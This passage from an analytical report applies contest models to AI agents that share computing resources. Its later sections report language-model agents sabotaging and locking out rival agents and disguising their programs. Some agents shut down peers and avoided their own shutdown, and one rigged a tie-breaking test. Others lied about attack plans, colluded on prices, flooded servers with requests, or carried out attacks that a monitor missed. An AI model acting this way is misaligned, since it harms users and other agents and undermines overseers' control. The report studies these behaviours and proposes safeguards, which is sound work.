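This auction is not a contest in the sense of model B, because the loser pays nothing. But if something similar happened in a contest, the agents would fight less than predicted, and an experimenter might attribute this to restraint when the cause was the starting values of their estimates. The safest check is to train agents with at least two algorithms and several starting values, and to let different algorithms play each other.

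In the bandwidth simulations of Ben Mazziane and colleagues, agents usually reached the equilibrium when they all used the same learning rule, though some rules needed more than 2,000 rounds. When some agents used one rule and the rest used another, they sometimes failed to reach it, but their average payoffs stayed close to the equilibrium payoffs.

### Copying successful neighbours

Agents can also learn by imitation. In the grid model of de Miguel-Arribas and colleagues, each agent cooperates, defects or fights, and tends to copy richer neighbours. When two cooperators meet, each gains 1. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains more than 1 and the cooperator gains nothing. If either agent is a fighter, both stake part of their resources, and the winner takes the loser's stake. New resources therefore come only from meetings between two cooperators or between a cooperator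 and a defector.

In runs with a decisiveness of 0.45 and little to gain from defecting, all agents ended up cooperating if they staked less than about 40 percent of their resources on fights. Above that level, fighters survived alongside cooperators. Fighters made up more than 40 percent of the population when agents staked about 80 percent, but their share fell at higher stakes because they lost too much when defeated. Fighters also helped cooperators by displacing defectors. When there was more to gain from defecting, cooperation survived in some settings only because fighters were present.

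Models A and B predict that agents fight more as decisiveness (m) rises. But on the grid, fighters died out once m was above about 0.6. Cooperators were richer on average than fighters, so they could stake more, and this advantage won them more fights as m rose. Agents also couldn't respond to a higher m by fighting harder, because the model fixes the fraction they stake.

This result shows that the contest models' predictions need not hold for agents that imitate, though it doesn't refute the models themselves. Training many agents and copying the highest scorers is more like imitation than best-response updating. Varying decisiveness in a population trained this way might have the opposite effect to the one model A predicts.

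### Discovering how to attack

All these learners have fighting as an option from the start and only have to decide how much to fight. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network stores the agent's policy, the agent has to discover how to attack, and its chance of doing so can fall quickly during training. Suppose an attack pays off only after five particular actions in a row, and the agent has eight actions to choose from. An agent acting at random performs the sequence once in about 33,000 attempts. If only one action in ten is random and the learned policy never picks any of the five, the agent performs it once in about 3 billion attempts.

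To check whether peaceful agents ever learned what an attack can earn, an experimenter could train agents to attack by rewarding hits, then remove that reward and continue the training. If the agents stop attacking, peace was probably their best choice. If they keep attacking and earn more by it, the peaceful agents had missed the opportunity.

Agents that learn from stored experience, as those in Gathering did, learn from encounters with both old and new versions of their rival, because the rival keeps learning too. This resembles fictitious play, which can steady learning, but it also means that an agent may keep attacking after its rival has found a defence.

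Discounting made removing a rival less worthwhile in Gathering, and it also lowers the effort that model B predicts. If an agent has to wait 50 steps for a prize of 12 and discounts it by 1 percent per step, the prize is worth only about 7.3 to the agent when it fights, and the predicted effort drops from 3 units to 1.8.

Developers sometimes let one network control all the agents, so that they share the same weights. The effect depends on the reward used in training. If training raises each agent's own reward and treats the other's behaviour as given, it pushes both towards 3 units, as it would with separate networks. If it raises their combined reward, the best policy is not to fight at all, because the prize is available without fighting and every unit spent on fighting is lost production. Shared weights also prevent one agent from learning to fight while the other learns to give way,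 unless each agent can observe which role to take.

### Language-model agents in a sustainability game

A language-model agent's weights usually stay fixed during a test, so it may have no learning process that could lead it to an equilibrium. Unless it works out the equilibrium from the rules, its behaviour may depend on its training text or the wording of the prompt.

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compared language-model agents with simple rule-based ones. Twenty agents, all running on OpenAI's gpt-5-mini, built factories and armies for up to 40 turns while drawing on a shared biosphere. Each agent could attack one neighbour per turn. An attacker with the larger army won and could take some of the neighbour's factories, but lost as many army units as the neighbour had. If the biosphere ran out, everyone lost. The researchers falsely told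 the agents that they could restore the biosphere.

The rule-based agents had preferences for production and attack that stayed fixed during each game. Bhandary and colleagues ran simulations with many random sets of preferences and selected the 1 percent that best matched the language-model games. These came close to the overall attack rates and the rise and fall of resources, but they did not capture how behaviour changed with the prompt. The overall match is modest evidence that language models follow simple rules, because the researchers chose the preferences after seeing the results.

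Some of the changes fit the agents' incentives. When agents could see their neighbours' resources, they attacked almost three times as often as when they couldn't. An attack succeeds only against a weaker army, so an agent that can't see its neighbours' resources has less reason to risk one. The games also lasted longer when agents could see these resources, which left more time for attacks.

Other changes are harder to explain by incentives. In some games, agents announced whom they would attack next. They broke 44 percent of these announcements when the prompt did not mention lying, and 65 percent when it explicitly allowed it. This permission changed none of the payoffs, and agents could already lie without it. They also attacked slightly more often with the permission, about 345 times per game instead of 312 to 321, but this difference may be due to chance.

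Agents promised peace and then attacked in at most about 2 percent of announcements. Most lies were empty threats or attacks on a different target from the one announced. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been avoiding retaliation or may have picked up the pattern in pre-training, but they did not test either explanation. Telling the agents which turn is the last could separate the two, because the motive to avoid retaliation should then disappear, while a habit from training text might remain.

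A shortage did not make these agents more aggressive either. When the biosphere started out small, telling agents how little was left reduced attacks from 284 to 223 per game. With only five games per version, this is weak evidence, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if mentioning scarcity were enough to make language models fight.

### Why people overspend

People learn during an experiment, yet they often spend more than the equilibrium predicts. In the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues, players who met a new opponent every round overspent by about a quarter. In the one by Reddmann and colleagues, attackers who had no chance to produce overspent by 58 percent.

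Random mistakes could produce part of this pattern. In model B with V = 12 and R = 10, the equilibrium effort of 3 units is well below the middle of the range. An agent that chooses 3 nine times in ten and otherwise picks any amount from 0 to 10 at random spends 3.2 on average. Agents also have less reason to correct overspending, because it lowers their payoff less than underspending by the same amount. Against a rival that spends 3, spending 5 instead of 3 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5, while spending 1 lowers it by 1.0.

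Mistakes cannot fully explain the overspending. In the experiment by Lacomba and colleagues, the equilibrium was exactly in the middle of the range, so random choices would have cancelled out, but people still overspent. Their spending also moved further from the prediction as they gained experience. Reddmann and colleagues' attackers had 20 units each, and random choice alone could explain their average spending only if they chose at random more than half of the time.

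An experimenter could tell mistakes apart from enjoyment of winning by changing the budget. A player who enjoys winning as much as 4 extra apples treats a prize of 12 as if it were 16, and should spend 4 units whether the budget is 10 or 20. An agent that chooses at random one time in ten should spend an average of 3.2 units with a budget of 10 and 3.7 with a budget of 20. The same comparison would work for trained agents, which make random choices but get no reward for winning itself, and for language-model agents, which may have learned from human text to value winning beyond the prize itself.

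## AI agents that share computers, money and other limited resources

Language-model agents now work on shared servers, where they need the same files, computing time and money. Some have attacked one another, and others have halted a shared system without attacking any other agent.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of one of the company's Claude models worked on the same program. Each copy had instructions to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and the researchers did 120 runs with each model.

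Copies of every model sabotaged one another. They quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, disguised their own and in many runs locked the others out of the system.

Anthropic classified a run as ending by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a solution. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. But in some of the Mythos 5 runs, one agent first won by force and then reversed its actions, so the number of truces is a poor measure of how often the agents attacked.

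The agents' goals conflicted because the program could end up in only one language. An agent that stopped fighting could not finish its task, whereas in model B it can still earn something by working. An agent therefore gave up almost nothing by continuing to fight, so the opportunity cost effect was about as strong as it can be.

The experiment always had three agents and one program, so it does not show that scarcity causes fighting. A faster server would not have helped, because the agents had enough computing time but disagreed about what to do with the program. The experiment also did not include a version in which all three agents had the same target language, which would have shown how much of the sabotage came from their conflicting goals.

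In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled their dispute over the program's language with a tournament. They compared how well the program ran in each language, and the losers let the winner have it. This resembles drawing lots for a prize that nobody can divide. The losers accepted the result, though nothing stopped them from going back to fighting. The tournament was not entirely fair, because one agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losing agents also gave up what their users had asked for.

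### A fight that nobody planned

The conflicting instructions were part of the experiment's design, but agents have also fought without them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, reports a case from the company's internal use in which Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems independently. A fault in the set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could send to an outside service. Many shut down other agents in their folder and took steps to avoid being shut down themselves.

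The company calls such fights very rare, and its monitoring found only this one instance. This fight is closer to the contest models than the experiment with three languages is, because the agents' goals were compatible. With enough resources, all of them could have solved their problems.

Even so, the shortage may not have been the cause. An agent that finds a second copy of its own program running may take it for a leftover and close it, without meaning to attack another agent. Some of the victims wrongly concluded that an automatic safety filter was stopping them. To find out whether scarcity mattered, an experimenter could start several agents in one folder and vary only the limit on requests.

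The same model, Mythos 5, made peace in 98 percent of the planned fights. The difference may have arisen because the agents in those fights worked out who was opposing them and left one another messages, whereas an agent that blames a filter has nobody to negotiate with. This is only a guess, because the two cases differ in many other ways.

A third kind of evidence comes from tests that encourage an attack. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, put an agent on a computer with too little free memory for its task. The agent could use less memory or shut down another agent's program. The prompt described shutting down rivals as a common way to compete, so an agent that did this was partly following a suggestion.

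This was one of five scenarios about undermining other agents. Across all five, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B model failed the test 48 percent of the time. A failure meant the agent carried out the attack and a monitoring program did not notice. The figure therefore depends on the agent's skill at attacking and hiding the attack as well as its willingness to attack, so it can't be used as an aggression rate.

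### When asking for more always pays

Agents can ruin a shared system just by sending it too many requests. In another of its experiments, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they began sending requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests.

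This is overuse, but it also resembles Tullock's lottery with nearly free tickets. In the earlier example of model B with a prize of 12, each agent made 3 attempts when an attempt took one unit of work. If an attempt took a ten-thousandth of a unit, each agent would make 30,000.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied overuse with a fixed budget. Five agents shared a server with 20 TFLOPS of computing power (one TFLOPS is a trillion calculations per second). In each of five rounds, every agent asked for between 2 and 8 TFLOPS. If the requests added up to 20 or less, each agent got what it had asked for. If they added up to a larger total S, an agent that had asked for x got only

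x × (20/S)²

The square makes overuse wasteful. If all five ask for 4, each gets 4, but if all five ask for 8, the total is 40 and each gets only 2, so half of the server's capacity is lost.

An agent that cares only about its own computing power should still always ask for 8. The table shows what it gets in four cases.

| | The other four ask for 4 each | The other four ask for 8 each |
|---|---|---|
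| It asks for 4 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| It asks for 8 | 5.6 | 2.0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Under this rule, an agent gets more by requesting more, as long as its request is smaller than the other requests combined. The other four agents always request at least 8 in total, so no agent can lose by requesting the maximum.

The agents in the experiment were supposed to do their own task well and avoid overloading the server. Huang and colleagues tested three prompts, only three times each, which put the task first, put avoiding overload first, or gave no order. The agents overloaded the server less with the last two, but no prompt ended the overuse. Despite the few runs, it is plausible that overuse would continue under all three, because the prompts changed the agents' stated priorities but not the rewards for a large request.

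### Agents that make the same choice

Agents that run on the same model are also likely to make the same choice at the same moment. When Anthropic started 30 agents together on a programming project, 18 of them independently chose the same name for their first code branch. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then stopped cooperating at the same time.

Agents that make identical choices can overload a shared resource even when average demand is below its capacity. Suppose a server has room for 60 jobs, and each of 100 agents sends one with a probability of one half. Average demand is then 50 jobs, whether or not the agents decide alike. If they decide independently, more than 60 jobs arrive about 2 percent of the time. If they all decide alike, either nobody sends a job or everybody does, so the server is overloaded half of the time.

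In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four language-model agents decided in each round whether to request one unit of a resource. The system could supply one unit or two, depending on the version. An agent gained a point if it made a request and there was enough for everyone who asked, or if it held back and there was not enough. Otherwise it lost a point. The agents could not communicate, but they saw the number of requests in recent rounds.

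Groups running on larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and groups on smaller models in 53.8 percent. For comparison, Mori and Johnson calculated what would happen if each agent made requests at random, with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. Three such agents sharing one unit would overload the system in 26 percent of rounds, and four sharing two units in 31 percent. They argue that the language models did worse because agents act together when they reason alike about the same history.

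That explanation is incomplete because the larger models must also have asked too often. They overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds. With a capacity of two, an overload takes at least three requests, so agents that overload the system in more than two thirds of rounds must average more than two requests per round. With a capacity of one, the same argument gives a threshold of one half, and 72.5 percent is above both thresholds.

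Under this scoring, an agent facing two others that each make a request one third of the time does better by always making one. If all three choose at random, requesting and holding back score equally well only when each agent makes a request half of the time, which overloads the system in 50 percent of rounds. With four agents and two units, the two options score equally well when each agent makes a request about 65 percent of the time, which overloads the system in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models overloaded the system in 53.8 percent of rounds, about as often as self-interested agents would, so only the larger models' rate needs further explanation.

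The comparison between larger and smaller models is also uncertain because other settings differed between the runs. Some agents were prompted with a personality, such as cautious or contrarian, which may have affected the results.

### Capacity and population

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies when more sophisticated agents share a resource better. Seven agents competed for between one and six places. Most ran on very small language models that predicted the next round's demand from demand in recent rounds. An agent could follow its model's prediction or go against it.

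Johnson compared five levels of sophistication. At the lowest level, agents requested places at random, using the same rule that Mori and Johnson used for comparison. Higher levels added different language models, the ability to learn from reward, and a tendency to form groups with agents that behaved similarly. Johnson did 20 runs of 500 rounds for each of the three higher levels simulated.

Which level did best depended on the ratio of capacity to population. The random agents overloaded the system least when it had places for fewer than about half of the agents. The two most sophisticated levels hardly ever overloaded it when it had places for more than about 60 percent. The shift happened at about the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

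The groups explain much of this. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three, with one agent left over. When one group requested places, the other tended to hold back, so demand was usually three or four places, which is too many when there are two but not when there are four. With one place, the agents that formed groups overloaded the system in 91.5 percent of rounds, while random agents would do so in about 26 percent. With five places, however, random agents would overload it 36 percent of the time, because they can't take turns.

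Under scarcity, the random agents, which were the lowest level, may have done best because they had better information, not because they were simpler. Their designer built in the right probability, which required knowing the capacity and the number of agents. The other agents never learned either number. Johnson also wrote the rule by which agents formed groups, so the results do not show that agents would form groups on their own.

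Johnson reports that some agents did very well even as the system failed. When the resource had one place, the agents that followed their model's predictions won 84 percent of rounds. But the system was overloaded in more than nine rounds in ten, and an agent won an overloaded round by holding back. These agents must have won at least three quarters of all rounds by correctly predicting the crowd and staying away, so they seldom got the resource.

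When planning a real system, it is useful to know whether it has enough capacity for the largest group of agents likely to act together. That group may include every agent if they all run on the same model with similar instructions.

### Prices and paid priority

Agents that compete for money can also avoid a fight at someone else's expense. In a pricing game run by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods that cost them all the same. Each agent's goal was to maximize its own profit, which normally leads sellers to undercut one another. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they matched one another's prices exactly by reading a public list.

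Such agreements do not always form. Huang and colleagues ran a similar market with three sellers that could exchange messages. Prices rose or stayed high in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt recommended long-term thinking, and in three of five when it also gave the agents a patient character. In the contest models' terms, the sellers in those runs saved the cost of competing, but their customers paid higher prices, so less conflict between agents is not always better for people.

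Money can also buy a place in a queue. In another experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C each had to run the same job on one processor, with a first stage of 6 hours and a second of 4. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent started with $180, just enough for a first stage at the lower price, and received $500 after finishing that stage. The queue began in the order A, B, C. An agent that had finished a stage could move one other agent to the front of the queue.

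In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B. Sometimes A did this to gain an ally, and C often reciprocated. In other cases A expected the same profit either way and wrote that the move "introduces instability for my competitors at no cost to me". This comes close to an attack as defined in the first section. When the move was free, A and C tended to take turns and use up all 20 cheap hours, so B could not finish.

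Huang and colleagues then charged $80 for each move. The alliance broke up after A finished both stages, and the researchers report fewer cases of some agents monopolising the cheap hours. This fits the prediction that attacks become rarer as they become more expensive.

But the fee did not help B. By the time A had finished, the processor had run for 16 hours. The 4 cheap hours left were too few for B's first stage, and B could not afford the hours after that. C finished only its first stage. Only one agent completed its job with the fee, compared with two without it, which is the most that 20 cheap hours allow. If the agents had kept to the original order, all three would have finished the first stage and none the second. An experimenter who counted only monopolies would therefore call the fee a success even though it reduced the amount of work done.

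### What each safeguard changes

Most proposed safeguards correspond to a quantity in the contest models. The table shows these quantities and how much evidence the studies in this section provide for each safeguard.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Evidence with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| More capacity | The gain from removing a rival, and the room for demand | Overuse only |
| Isolation and quotas | The prize, V | Indirect |
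| Costlier attacks | The price of an attack, k | One experiment with a fee |
| Identity and communication | Whether agents can reach a deal | Indirect, and mixed |
| Enforceable allocation | Decisiveness, m | Only that instructions were not enough |
| A human arbiter | Who settles the dispute | None |

**More capacity** prevents overuse if there is enough of it, but a small increase may make attacks more tempting. Suppose five agents share 20 TFLOPS equally and each can use up to 8. Each gets 4, and would get 5 if there were one fewer agent. If the owner expands the server to 30 TFLOPS, each gets 6, and would get 7.5 with one fewer. The gain from removing a rival has risen from 1 TFLOPS to 1.5. The gain disappears only when capacity reaches 40 TFLOPS and every agent has all it can use. If an attack takes computing time, the amount of computation the attacker gives up rises along with the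 gain. If the attacker instead pays a fixed amount, such as a fine, the expansion strengthens the rapacity effect. None of the studies with language-model agents measured attacks at several levels of capacity.

**Isolation and quotas** remove the incentive to fight. If each agent has a fixed 4 TFLOPS that no other agent can use, the others gain nothing by removing it. However, an idle agent's share is wasted. Separate folders would probably have prevented the fight among the agents solving mathematics problems, though the agents would still have shared the limit on requests.

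Some agents seem to avoid conflict by isolating themselves. When Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, and most of their changes made it into the game, but they hardly worked together. Agents on Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted, so agents can avoid such conflicts without isolating themselves. All the games were poor.

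Agents should attack less often when attacks take more money or effort, as they did in the queue with the fee. On a server, the simplest way to make attacks harder is to take away the permissions that help an agent carry them out. The agents with the three programming languages had administrator rights, so they could lock out a rival with little effort. The researchers compared different models but not different permissions, so nobody knows how much those rights contributed to the attacks. A fine may not deter an agent whose user pays it, or one that is about to fail at its task anyway.

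**Identity and communication** help agents find a deal inside the bargaining range. An agent first has to know that its opponent is another agent with its own instructions, not a fault or an enemy. Many of the truces among the agents with different languages began when one of them explained its task in a message or a shared file, but that experiment had no version without messages for comparison. Chupilkin's security dilemma did include that comparison, and wars were less common when agents could send messages, though the reason was unclear. The risk, as the pricing game shows, is that agents can use the same channel to agree on prices. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents could settle on common rules, and says its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on the model.

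With **enforceable allocation**, a program divides the resource, so the agents don't decide who gets what. If each agent's share doesn't depend on how hard it tries to get more, decisiveness is zero and model B predicts no fighting. In the experiment with 20 TFLOPS, the server could have limited each agent to an equal share whenever demand was too high. An agent that asked for 8 would then have got 4, the same as if it had asked for 4, without reducing anyone else's share.

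A lottery would work for resources that come in whole units. In the game with three agents and one unit, a program that drew one agent at random each round would never overload the system or waste the unit. When the agents instead choose independently at random, they overload it about a quarter of the time. Mori and Johnson recommend something similar to a lottery, in which language models do the general reasoning and a random procedure decides who gets access.

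A rule can be bad even if it is enforced. The computer enforced every rule of the processor queue, including the one that let A push B back. A designer has to check what a self-interested agent would do under a rule, as well as whether the agent can break it. None of the experiments described here compared an enforced limit with instructions alone, but the three prompts failed, which is a reason to make that comparison.

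Three agents with three different instructions cannot work out which one their users would prefer, but a human arbiter can decide. Some of the agents with the different languages asked for a human to step in. The experiment did not test whether this would have ended the conflict sooner.

In the closest test, Huang and colleagues had three AI agents with conflicting cultural norms plan a festival over ten rounds, with a fourth as mediator. When the mediator only summarised the others' positions, one of three runs sometimes reached the score that counted as agreement. When it also proposed compromises, all three runs reached that score within a few rounds and stayed there. However, the mediator gave the scores, so it was judging its own success, and the agents were not competing for a resource.

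A person is also a slow arbiter. If somebody takes ten minutes to respond, an agent that sends 30 requests a second will have sent 18,000 by then. The system would have to pause the agents, or at least limit their requests, until the arbiter decides.
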